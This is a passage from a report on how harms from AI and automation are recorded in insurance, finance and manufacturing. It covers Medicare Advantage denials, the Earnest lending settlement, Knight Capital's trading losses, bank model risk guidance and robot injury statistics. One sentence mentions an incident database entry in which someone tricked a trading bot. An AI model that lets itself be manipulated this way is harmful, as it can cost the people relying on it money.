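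The statistics also come from a different kind of appeal. The inspector general counted how often insurers reversed their own decisions about admissions, whereas patients who want to stay longer can appeal to independent review organisations. Among the plaintiffs, according to the complaint, Glennette Kell won one of these independent appeals and lost two, Carol Clemens lost three and Frank Perry lost at least four. People who lose have more reason to sue, so the sample is biased, but it doesn't support a 90% reversal rate for continued stays.

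### What state regulators ask insurers

In the United States, states regulate most insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has surveyed insurers about AI by line of business. It found that 88% of 193 auto insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, as did 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers. In its health survey, published in 2025, 84% of 93 companies already used AI.

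These percentages can't be used to rank the four lines, because the first three include companies that were only considering AI. They also measure exposure poorly, because a company that uses AI to sort its mail counts the same as one that uses it to review a million claims.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin says that existing insurance law applies to decisions insurers make with AI, and that insurers should keep a written programme covering governance, testing and outside suppliers. Each state chooses whether to issue the bulletin, and about half had done so by the end of 2025. The NAIC has since developed an evaluation tool, which is a standard set of questions for examining insurers, and it planned to pilot the tool with a dozen states in 2026. The questions cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how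 it governs that use, which systems carry the most risk and what data they use.

The tool should help regulators find systems that customers never hear about. It may add few incidents to public counts, since regulators usually keep examination material confidential. It will also be of limited use for Medicare Advantage, which the federal government largely regulates.

### Laws that put a clinician in charge

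Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Its law also bars insurers from basing such decisions only on data about groups of patients. Arizona and Texas passed restrictions on automated denials in 2025.

Even if Lokken's state had had such a law, it probably would not have helped him, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Courts still apply that principle strictly. In July 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a state-law challenge to how UnitedHealthcare markets these plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, according to KFF.

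Requiring a clinician to make the decision doesn't ensure that the clinician thinks about the case. UnitedHealth says physicians already make every denial, so it could comply with a law like California's without changing anything, even if those physicians routinely defer to an algorithm's estimate. Cigna's doctors allegedly made the formal decision to deny claims at a rate of one a second, which would have left them no time to read the files.

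There is little good evidence on how meaningful the physician's review usually is. The 97% reversal rate for naviHealth is suggestive because the company says physicians made those denials without the algorithm. The files may have been incomplete, or the physicians may have reviewed them badly. Either way, involving a physician didn't prevent denials that were later reversed. A direct test would give physicians the same files with and without nH Predict's estimate and compare how often they end coverage. The difference would measure automation bias, and the average time per file would also be informative.

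### Why databases miss these denials

A patient knows that an insurer has denied care but usually doesn't know that software was involved. The reason given for Lokken's denial was that "More inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary". The complaint alleges that naviHealth staff refuse requests for nH Predict reports, saying they are proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this allegation. If it is true, most cases would fail at attribution, the second of the six filters a harm must pass to be recorded in a database.

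Proving the harm is also difficult. Anyone can check whether a court case exists, but no public source lists how many days a 91-year-old should spend in rehabilitation. Patients may die before anyone settles the question, as Lokken did while his appeals were pending. Even a database editor who knew that nH Predict was involved would struggle to apply the AI Incident Database's but-for test, because a physician might have issued the same denial without the algorithm.

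Journalists got past some of these obstacles by talking to staff and obtaining internal documents. The complaint's footnotes cite the health news site STAT for the 1% target, the six million patients and the claim that denials often start within 14 days, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm STAT's reporting on those points. The court-ordered documents could provide separate evidence, if the public ever sees them.

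Better government data would help only partly. According to KFF, Medicare is piloting collecting denial figures by plan and type of service in 2026 and expects to collect them from all plans in 2027. The inspector general wants records of individual requests that also identify the contractor. If those records also showed which software influenced each decision, researchers could compare denials and reversals with and without the software. They would still need to review a sample of unappealed denials to estimate how many were wrong.

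## Credit, trading and client advice in finance

People refused a bank loan, like patients whose insurer stops paying for care, can't tell whether an algorithm influenced the decision. This may partly explain why finance has so few recorded AI incidents despite its wide use of AI. By April 2026, more than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI to some extent and 52% were experimenting with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). Anthropic says the ten largest Fortune 500 banks use its Claude models, and Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Yet the AI Incident Database added only one finance incident between May and July 2026, in which someone tricked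 a trading bot.

The kind of work firms give to AI probably matters too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI are back-office functions. For example, 79% of respondents had at least piloted AI for process automation and 75% for data visualisation. An error in an internal chart can cost a bank money without any customer seeing it. Customers do see errors in the emails they receive. At Barclays's volume, a mistake in one email in 10,000 would mean 12 faulty emails a day, but a customer who received one would probably complain to the bank rather than to a journalist.

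### Four kinds of harm

Recorded harms in finance include biased credit decisions, runaway trading, false claims about AI and deepfake fraud. The table gives an example of each.

| Harm | Example | Who ran the system | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased credit decisions | Earnest, 2025 | A lender | A state attorney general announced a settlement |
| Runaway trading | Knight Capital, 2012 | A stockbroker | The firm's orders disrupted a public market |
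| False claims about AI | Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 | Nobody, at least not as advertised | A federal regulator brought charges |
| Deepfake fraud | Arup, 2024 | Criminals | Hong Kong police described the case |

Only the Earnest case involves a financial firm's own AI allegedly harming its customers. Knight's software followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data.

### Earnest's lending models

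Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), one input to Earnest's model was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a school default on their loans. For one product, this variable allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

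Using a school's default rate in a credit model can disadvantage some racial groups even if race is not an input. Two applicants with the same income and credit history will get different scores if their schools have different default rates, and the penalty falls hardest on groups whose members more often attend schools with high rates. The variable may also help predict who will default, so a lender that tests only the accuracy of its predictions could see it as an improvement.

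The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another. It also alleged that Earnest trained the models on arbitrary human decisions and used a "Knockout Rule" to automatically deny applications because of immigration status. Such a rule doesn't require machine learning, so some of the alleged harm came from ordinary automation.

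Earnest also allegedly sent inaccurate notices to the people it turned down. Such a notice is often the only explanation an applicant gets, so an inaccurate one makes it harder to trace the refusal to a model. Earnest had used AI-based underwriting since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). If the problems began then, they went on for about eleven years before becoming public.

No court tested these claims, because the parties settled through an assurance of discontinuance, which took the place of a court order (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). Earnest agreed to drop the school variable and the immigration rule, adopt written AI policies and report regularly to the attorney general. The office didn't announce how many applicants the models had harmed, so the settlement can't be used to calculate a harm rate.

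A lender could look for this fault before launch by scoring past applicants with and without the school variable and comparing approval rates by race. American lenders generally can't ask student loan applicants about their race, so the lender would have to estimate it from names and addresses, which adds some error.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the sequence in an order the following year:

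1. Knight wrote new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once activated a function called Power Peg.
2. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 the firm moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
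3. In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
4. When the market opened, that server treated the flag as an instruction to run Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that it had already filled them.

While processing 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. Its staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

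Knight could not hide the harm, because other traders could see strange prices within minutes and Knight was a listed company facing a loss that threatened its survival. A lender that unfairly rejects some applicants faces no such crisis and may even look more profitable for a while.

### False claims and fake executives

*Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) mentions that the SEC has also punished firms for "AI washing", or misrepresenting their use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them to settle. Delphia had told clients it used machine learning on their data to choose investments, but the SEC found it didn't have the capabilities it claimed. In October 2024 Rimar Capital and two of its leaders settled similar charges for $310,000, after raising nearly $4 million with claims about automated trading.

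Investors can lose money this way, but the harm comes from a false statement rather than the use or failure of an AI system, so these cases don't fit the definition of an AI incident. A count of all "AI enforcement actions" in finance would include cases against firms that had no AI.

In deepfake fraud, criminals outside the firm use the AI. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million). Arup isn't a financial firm, but the fraud targeted its finance staff and moved money through bank accounts. A bank could prepare for such attacks by testing its identity checks and payment controls.

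American banks must report suspected fraud to the government. In November 2024 the Treasury's financial crime unit described a rise in reports involving deepfakes and asked banks to label them with a standard phrase. Officials can use the phrase to count these reports, but outsiders have no way to do so, because federal law bars banks from disclosing that they have filed one.

### No incidents in filings, many errors in a survey

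Two 2026 studies give very different impressions of how often AI goes wrong in finance. One is *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, which Oxford Economics produced in partnership with HCLTech, a technology company that sells AI services. The researchers reviewed earlier work and used software to search the SEC's database of company filings. According to HCLTech's summary, they found no explicit references to AI incidents. Oxford Economics says financial firms instead wrote briefly about AI products and about general risks such as new laws, operational errors and outside suppliers.

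Alfi and Cone describe their search but don't say how many filings or firms it covered. A null result from 50 filings would mean much less than one from 5,000. They also propose a way to classify incidents and their costs, but haven't yet tested it with people in the industry.

The other study comes from Macabacus, which sells software for building financial models and presentations. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users, and that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The 62% includes errors that only a colleague saw, despite that title and the similar title of Macabacus' press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a* (2026). Randall doesn't say how many of the users responded.

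Many of the 62% were guessing. Randall reports that 46% of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". If so, about a third of all respondents more firmly believed that an error got through. If the 46% is instead a share of everyone who answered, only 16% did. Macabacus also has an interest in the result, because firms that worry about errors may buy tools for checking documents.

In the survey, only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, including approved tools, accuracy checks and structured review. But 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say AI had made them more confident in their work (43% against 29%). This could be a problem if juniors produce most of the drafts and pass on errors they haven't noticed.

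The two studies are compatible because the survey asks individuals about errors of any size, while listed companies only have to disclose incidents that are material, meaning important to investors. Accountants often start with 5% of pre-tax profit as a rough threshold, though the SEC warns against relying on a percentage alone. For a bank that earns $10 billion before tax, 5% is $500 million, more than Knight lost. Thousands of wrong figures in client presentations could fall below that threshold.

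The gap therefore suggests that companies record almost none of their everyday errors in their filings. It doesn't show that those errors do much damage, because while some will have misled a client into a bad deal, others will have been as minor as a wrong label on a chart.

### How banks check their models

Banks have been managing the risks of statistical models since long before chatbots. Their main method is called model risk management, and it has four steps:

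1. **Inventory.** The bank keeps a list of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand their risks.
2. **Independent validation.** Experts with enough independence to be objective examine a model's design, data and results. For a credit model, they might compare predicted defaults with actual ones.
3. **Approval.** The bank decides whether to use the model, for what purpose and within what limits.
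4. **Monitoring.** Staff keep checking the model's performance after launch, and adjust or replace it if conditions change.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on this process in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, all three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

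The new version keeps the basic process but leaves banks more discretion. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, though an urgent business need can justify using it before validation, with extra controls. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

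The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems themselves, a gap that American Banker also criticises. In April, the agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use such systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

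Most of the systems discussed here would get past this process or fall outside it. Knight's router would probably not count as a model, because the guidance excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory. Barclays's email tool would be excluded as generative AI if an American bank ran it. A credit model like Earnest's would count, but the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so validators who compared predicted and actual defaults could approve an accurate model that treated one group unfairly. Catching that unfairness requires a separate fair-lending test.

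### Live testing in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial services, has taken a more hands-on approach through its live testing scheme. The regulator's technical staff help firms develop, assess and deploy AI in real markets (FCA, *AI Live Testing*, 2025). The scheme combines evaluation before deployment with monitoring afterwards.

The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second has eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and began testing in April 2026, according to the FCA (2026). Scottish Widows, a pensions and investment company, appears in both, so the scheme has covered 14 different firms. Their projects include AI that makes payments, detects money laundering or gives consumers insights into their credit scores. The FCA's technical partner is Advai, which specialises in testing AI.

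The FCA plans to publish an evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027. Even favourable results will be hard to generalise, because firms apply to join and the FCA chooses among them. A firm with a badly managed system has little reason to volunteer for its regulator's scrutiny. To measure how much the scheme reduces harm, the FCA would need to compare participants with similar firms that applied but didn't get a place.

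The FCA has also given advice to firms outside the scheme. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing. It concentrates on the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. American banking regulators had left agentic systems out of their guidance seven months earlier. The FCA is applying its existing rules to AI rather than writing special ones.

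### Prevention or confidentiality

These checks could keep incidents out of the databases by preventing harm, or by ensuring that only the firm and its regulator hear about it. They probably do both, but there is more direct evidence that they keep harm confidential.

The Knight case is some evidence that checks can prevent harm. A second technician comparing the eight servers could have found the missing code, and a test of the old function could have exposed its fault. But this is only one case, and a proper study would compare error rates in similar systems with and without independent validation. Banks have little reason to publish those figures.

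A lack of reported incidents is better evidence of safety for some harms than for others. If an AI trading system lost hundreds of millions of dollars in an hour, other traders would probably notice, so the lack of well-known cases suggests that such losses are rare. The same reasoning doesn't work for biased lending or bad advice, because customers usually can't see what went wrong.

Private records support the confidentiality explanation. Federal rules keep bank examiners' findings confidential. According to Deloitte, banks can also flag AI-related events in an operational risk classification system from ORX, an industry association. The flag helps a bank track its own incidents without disclosing them publicly.

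Britain's FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. A failing could be as minor as missing paperwork, so the figure isn't a count of harmful incidents, but the regulator evidently knows about many more problems than the incident databases contain.

### From federal agencies to the states

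Enforcement is one of the few ways such problems become public, and US federal agencies have pulled back from an important part of it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the kind of discrimination alleged against Earnest. That July, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. When it issued the new model guidance in April 2026, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

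Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of state enforcement after this federal retreat. The retreat may not have caused the settlement, because Massachusetts had warned companies in April 2024, under the previous administration, that its existing consumer and discrimination laws applied to AI. One $2.5 million settlement is also little evidence that states can replace federal agencies across the lending market.

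The shift has been smaller for false claims to investors. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by misrepresenting how much of the app's work AI did. A database built from federal actions could therefore include more cases of exaggerated claims about AI and fewer of biased AI, even if lenders' models were no fairer than before.

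State enforcement also reaches some lenders more easily than others. State officials can sue national banks under some state laws, but they generally can't inspect the banks' internal records as federal examiners can. If states bring most future cases, the public record may contain more cases against student loan companies and online lenders than against large banks, regardless of whose models do more harm.

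## Robot injuries and hidden failures in manufacturing

A worker injured by a robot knows the cause, unlike a borrower who may never learn that a model refused the loan. American employers must also report the most severe of these injuries to the government, so official records cover factory robot injuries much better than harm from lending models. Hardly any of these injuries appear in AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added no manufacturing entries between May and July 2026, probably in part because most of the robots that injure people don't use AI.

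### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the standard figure for American deaths, 41, based on a search of a federal census of fatal work injuries. Manufacturing accounted for 32 of the deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 34 and mobile robots in seven. At least 24 deaths occurred during maintenance.

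The number of deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American installations grew at a similar pace, deaths per robot fell a lot. But 41 is probably an undercount, because Layne had to search short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The figure is also old, though *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from NIOSH, the federal institute where Layne worked, still uses it.

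*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in employers' reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

These reports cover only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and come from only 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's study, runs its own safety programme and so isn't included.

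A lower threshold for counting injuries produces far more cases. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims in one state, or about 54 a year, while the OSHA reports average about ten a year across 32 jurisdictions. Most of the Ohio injuries were minor, and 85% of claims involved no more than a week off work. Many had little to do with the robot's actions. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, was involved in 222 claims, and the robot had no power in 202.

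Ohio's manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Better safety standards may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues suggest, but many car plants also closed for weeks in 2020 because of the pandemic. The researchers couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Manufacturing used 89% of industrial robots and had 355 of the accidents, or roughly three times as many per robot as other sectors (355 ÷ 89 against 14 ÷ 11). This estimate rests on only 14 accidents outside manufacturing, and factory robots may simply run longer hours.

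### How a typical accident happens

The Machine Record, an online register of accidents involving machines, describes a death in March 2018 in *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*:

1. A 63-year-old employee entered a robotic cell, the guarded area where robots work, to adjust a sensor.
2. The employee told the operator to restart the equipment, to check that the adjustment had worked.
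3. The employee watched the three robots complete two cycles without trouble.
4. During the third cycle, the employee stepped into the area around one of the robots.
5. The robot moved down, hit the employee's head and pushed it onto a frame for holding parts. A probe on the frame pierced the employee's skull.

Nothing in this account suggests that the robot malfunctioned. It was running its cycle, and the employee was in its path. In the register's entry on a similar 2017 injury, *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*, a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails, and the robot cycled and pinned the worker against a conveyor.

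A machine that appears to have stopped may only be waiting for a signal. Layne describes a worker who died after someone or something accidentally tripped a light sensor, which set a robotic platform moving. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again. Of the 24 maintenance deaths Layne reports, 17 include details of the task, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

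The usual precaution is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and locks the switch so nobody can turn it back on. Lockout should work whatever software the robot runs. But it can't protect workers when they need the robot powered and moving to troubleshoot it, as sometimes happens and did in the 2018 case.

### Fixed programs and learned control

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, with simple conditions such as waiting for a part to arrive. It is dangerous mainly because it makes the planned movement even when someone is in the way. A robot with learned control uses a model trained on data to decide, for example, where to grip an object or whether the shape ahead is a person. It poses the same danger, and it can also misjudge a scene and make a movement that nobody planned.

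Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded which kind of control each robot had. Layne says most of the fatal cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. None of the accidents described above has been traced to a learned component, but the Ohio descriptions are only one to three sentences long, so such cases can't be ruled out.

The answer makes an enormous difference to the sector's count:

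| What counts as a case | US deaths, 1992–2017 | OSHA severe-injury accidents, 2015–2022 | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any robot, any sector | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Any robot, manufacturing only | 32 | Not available | 808 |
| Mobile robots only, any sector | 7 | 23 | 64 |
| Learned component identified as the cause | Not recorded | Not available | Not recorded |

If every robot injury counted as an AI incident, Ohio's factories alone would add 808 entries, about half as many as the whole AIID held in July 2026. No injury in these studies would qualify if an entry required evidence that a learned component caused the harm. Even the three AIID incidents that Georgetown's CSET assigned to manufacturing didn't meet CSET's definition of harm.

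The AIAAIC Repository, whose scope includes ordinary automation, could reasonably include accidents that the AIID excludes. The Machine Record covers both industrial robots and driverless cars. A broad register is useful to a factory safety manager, who needs to prevent injuries from every kind of machine. The narrow count is better for deciding which AI systems to evaluate, because the broad one would attribute to AI accidents that a padlock on a power switch could have prevented.

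### Mobile robots and humanoids

Mobile robots have to share corridors with workers, so they can't be fenced off and depend on sensors to avoid people. They account for 17% of the deaths in Layne's study, 30% of the accidents found by Sanders and colleagues and 6% of the Ohio claims. These shares don't form a trend, because they cover different years and severities of injury.

There is little evidence about warehouses. Transport, warehousing and utilities together had only four of the 1,076 Ohio claims. That count is probably a poor guide to today's warehouses, because the data end in 2020 and leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

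Mobile robots don't necessarily use AI either. A vehicle can follow laser markers and stop whenever a sensor detects an obstacle, without any learned software. In one Ohio claim that looks much like the accidents in robotic cells, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand.

Humanoid robots are more likely to use learned control because fixed rules for walking and handling varied objects are hard to write. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reported in August that experts doubted the robots would deliver the promised efficiency gains.

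Legs also make a robot harder to stop safely. A robotic arm bolted to the floor can usually stop where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which leaves it less far to fall.

In September 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Unitree nearly kicked an engineer in the face during a test, the Greek news site iefimerida reported. The engineer wasn't hurt, so this was a hazard. The kick alone doesn't show whether learned software, a faulty sensor or a mistaken command caused it.

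### Lawsuits over robots

In the best-known lawsuit involving humanoid robots, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company over his firing. He filed the suit in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

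Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to The Rundown Robotics.

If the refrigerator story is true, it helps show how much force the robot can exert, but not how often it malfunctions. A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are either, because the case is about why Figure dismissed Gruendel.

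Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025). He says a conventional robotic arm knocked him unconscious while he was helping to disassemble it at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California.

Tesla has asked the court to dismiss the case because California's workers' compensation law bars such claims, Manufacturing Dive reported. Workers' compensation generally covers an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages without proof of fault, but the employee can't sue the employer. The employee may still be able to sue the company that made the robot.

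This arrangement helps explain why robot injuries seldom reach court. The 1,076 Ohio claims averaged $7,718, and most workers with a claim that small would have little reason to hire a lawyer even if they could sue. A count of lawsuits would therefore miss nearly all robot injuries, whether or not the robots used AI.

### Inspection and maintenance software

Much of the AI in a factory has no physical contact with workers. Inspection models check images of parts for defects, and maintenance models use data such as vibration or temperature to predict when a machine will break. Their mistakes cost money, but manufacturers usually record the loss as something other than an AI failure.

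Suppose a factory makes a million parts a year, of which 1,000 are defective. Its inspection model catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the good ones. The factory will ship 20 defective parts and throw away 4,995 good ones. Its accounts will show the rejected parts as scrap. If one of the 20 later breaks and the company issues a recall, the notice will probably describe the faulty part rather than the software that passed it.

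A false alarm from a maintenance model stops a production line unnecessarily, and a missed warning leads to a breakdown. Managers may record both as downtime, which also has many causes unrelated to AI.

When an AI inspection system wrongly scraps a part, only the factory loses money, so no outsider has a reason to complain, whereas an invented citation in a lawyer's filing affects people outside the firm. If the system passes a defective part that hurts a customer, an editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) would still have to ask whether a human inspector would have missed it too. Very little public evidence exists about these failures, so we can infer almost nothing about how common they are from the absence of entries.

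### Testing the whole installation

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision, the first major one since 2011, took nearly eight years. According to OEM Magazine, it makes four main changes:

- It states functional safety requirements explicitly, where the old version often implied them. Functional safety concerns whether protective functions work when needed, such as stopping the robot when someone opens a gate.
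- It brings in the rules for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document.
- It adds cybersecurity requirements.
- It sorts robots into classes and gives methods for testing the safety functions of each class.

None of these is specifically about systems that keep learning.

The standard has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* notes that it doesn't treat the robot as a complete machine. Part 2 covers the installation. The distinction matters because the same arm may be fairly harmless moving foam blocks and lethal holding a blade. When *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* appeared in 2025, the United States and Canada were working on their own versions.

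Europe has put similar principles into law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a manufacturer to assess a machine's risks in this order:

1. Define the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from the likelihood and severity of injury.
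4. Decide which risks need reducing.
5. Remove the hazard through design if possible. If not, add protection such as guards, and warn users about any remaining risk.

The assessment must cover machines that work together as a unit. Where jams are likely, the manufacturer must also provide a safe way to clear them. Clearing jams was one of the most common tasks in the maintenance deaths Layne studied.

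### Machines that keep learning

Testing before sale can't cover everything a machine might learn later, so the Machinery Regulation limits what learning may change. Manufacturers must consider foreseeable changes in a machine's behaviour, prevent the machine from going beyond its defined task and movement space, and make it possible to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create danger. For example, a warehouse robot could learn a faster route as long as it still obeyed its speed limit near people.

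Software-based safety systems in these machines must also record data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. It could help establish whether a learned component caused an injury. But the data is recorded only to show authorities, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation, so it is unlikely to add many entries to public databases.

An outside body must assess six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of them are safety components and embedded safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A robot that learns to paint better but has a conventional safety system wouldn't fall into either category.

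The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Most AI systems in use are frozen. Under the narrower reading, a frozen model that detects people near a machine could avoid the outside assessment required for self-evolving systems, even though it can still fail to recognise someone.

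In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP says lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the EU adopts AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on relevant standards developed under the AI Act.

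## Do recorded harms follow adoption?

American manufacturers have very few AI incidents on record, and they use AI less than firms in the other four sectors. This fits the adoption explanation, since less use of AI leaves fewer chances for harm. Law and finance fit it badly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added twelve legal incidents between May and July 2026 and only one in finance, even though similar shares of firms in the two sectors use AI.

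### AI use in the five sectors

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best single source for comparing AI use across sectors. Every two weeks, the bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It publishes rates for both broad sectors and subsectors. The table below uses the broad rates, so two of its five sectors, finance and insurance, share a rate. The rate for law firms also covers accountants, consultants, engineers and computer services firms, as Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

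Several analysts have published sector rates from the survey. Allen gives year-end figures for professional services and finance, and Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) gives one for manufacturing. The healthcare rates come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the July rates come from an analysis by the office company WeWork, reprinted in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

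| Sector | Census category | Firms using AI, winter 2025–26 | Newest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 37.6% (July 2026) |
| Finance | Finance and insurance | 30% | 36.0% (July 2026) |
| Insurance | Finance and insurance | 30% | 36.0% (July 2026) |
| Healthcare | Health care and social assistance | 21% | 25.3% (1 November 2026) |
| Manufacturing | Manufacturing | 12% | 12% (winter figure) |
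| All businesses | All sectors | 18% | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

Professional services and finance are too close to rank reliably. Their rates differed by 1.6 percentage points in July, and Goldschlag, an economist who analysed the same survey, puts the standard error of a sector's rate at 1 to 3 points. In a separate survey of workers, which Allen also reports, finance was slightly ahead, with 63% using generative AI at work compared with 62% in professional services.

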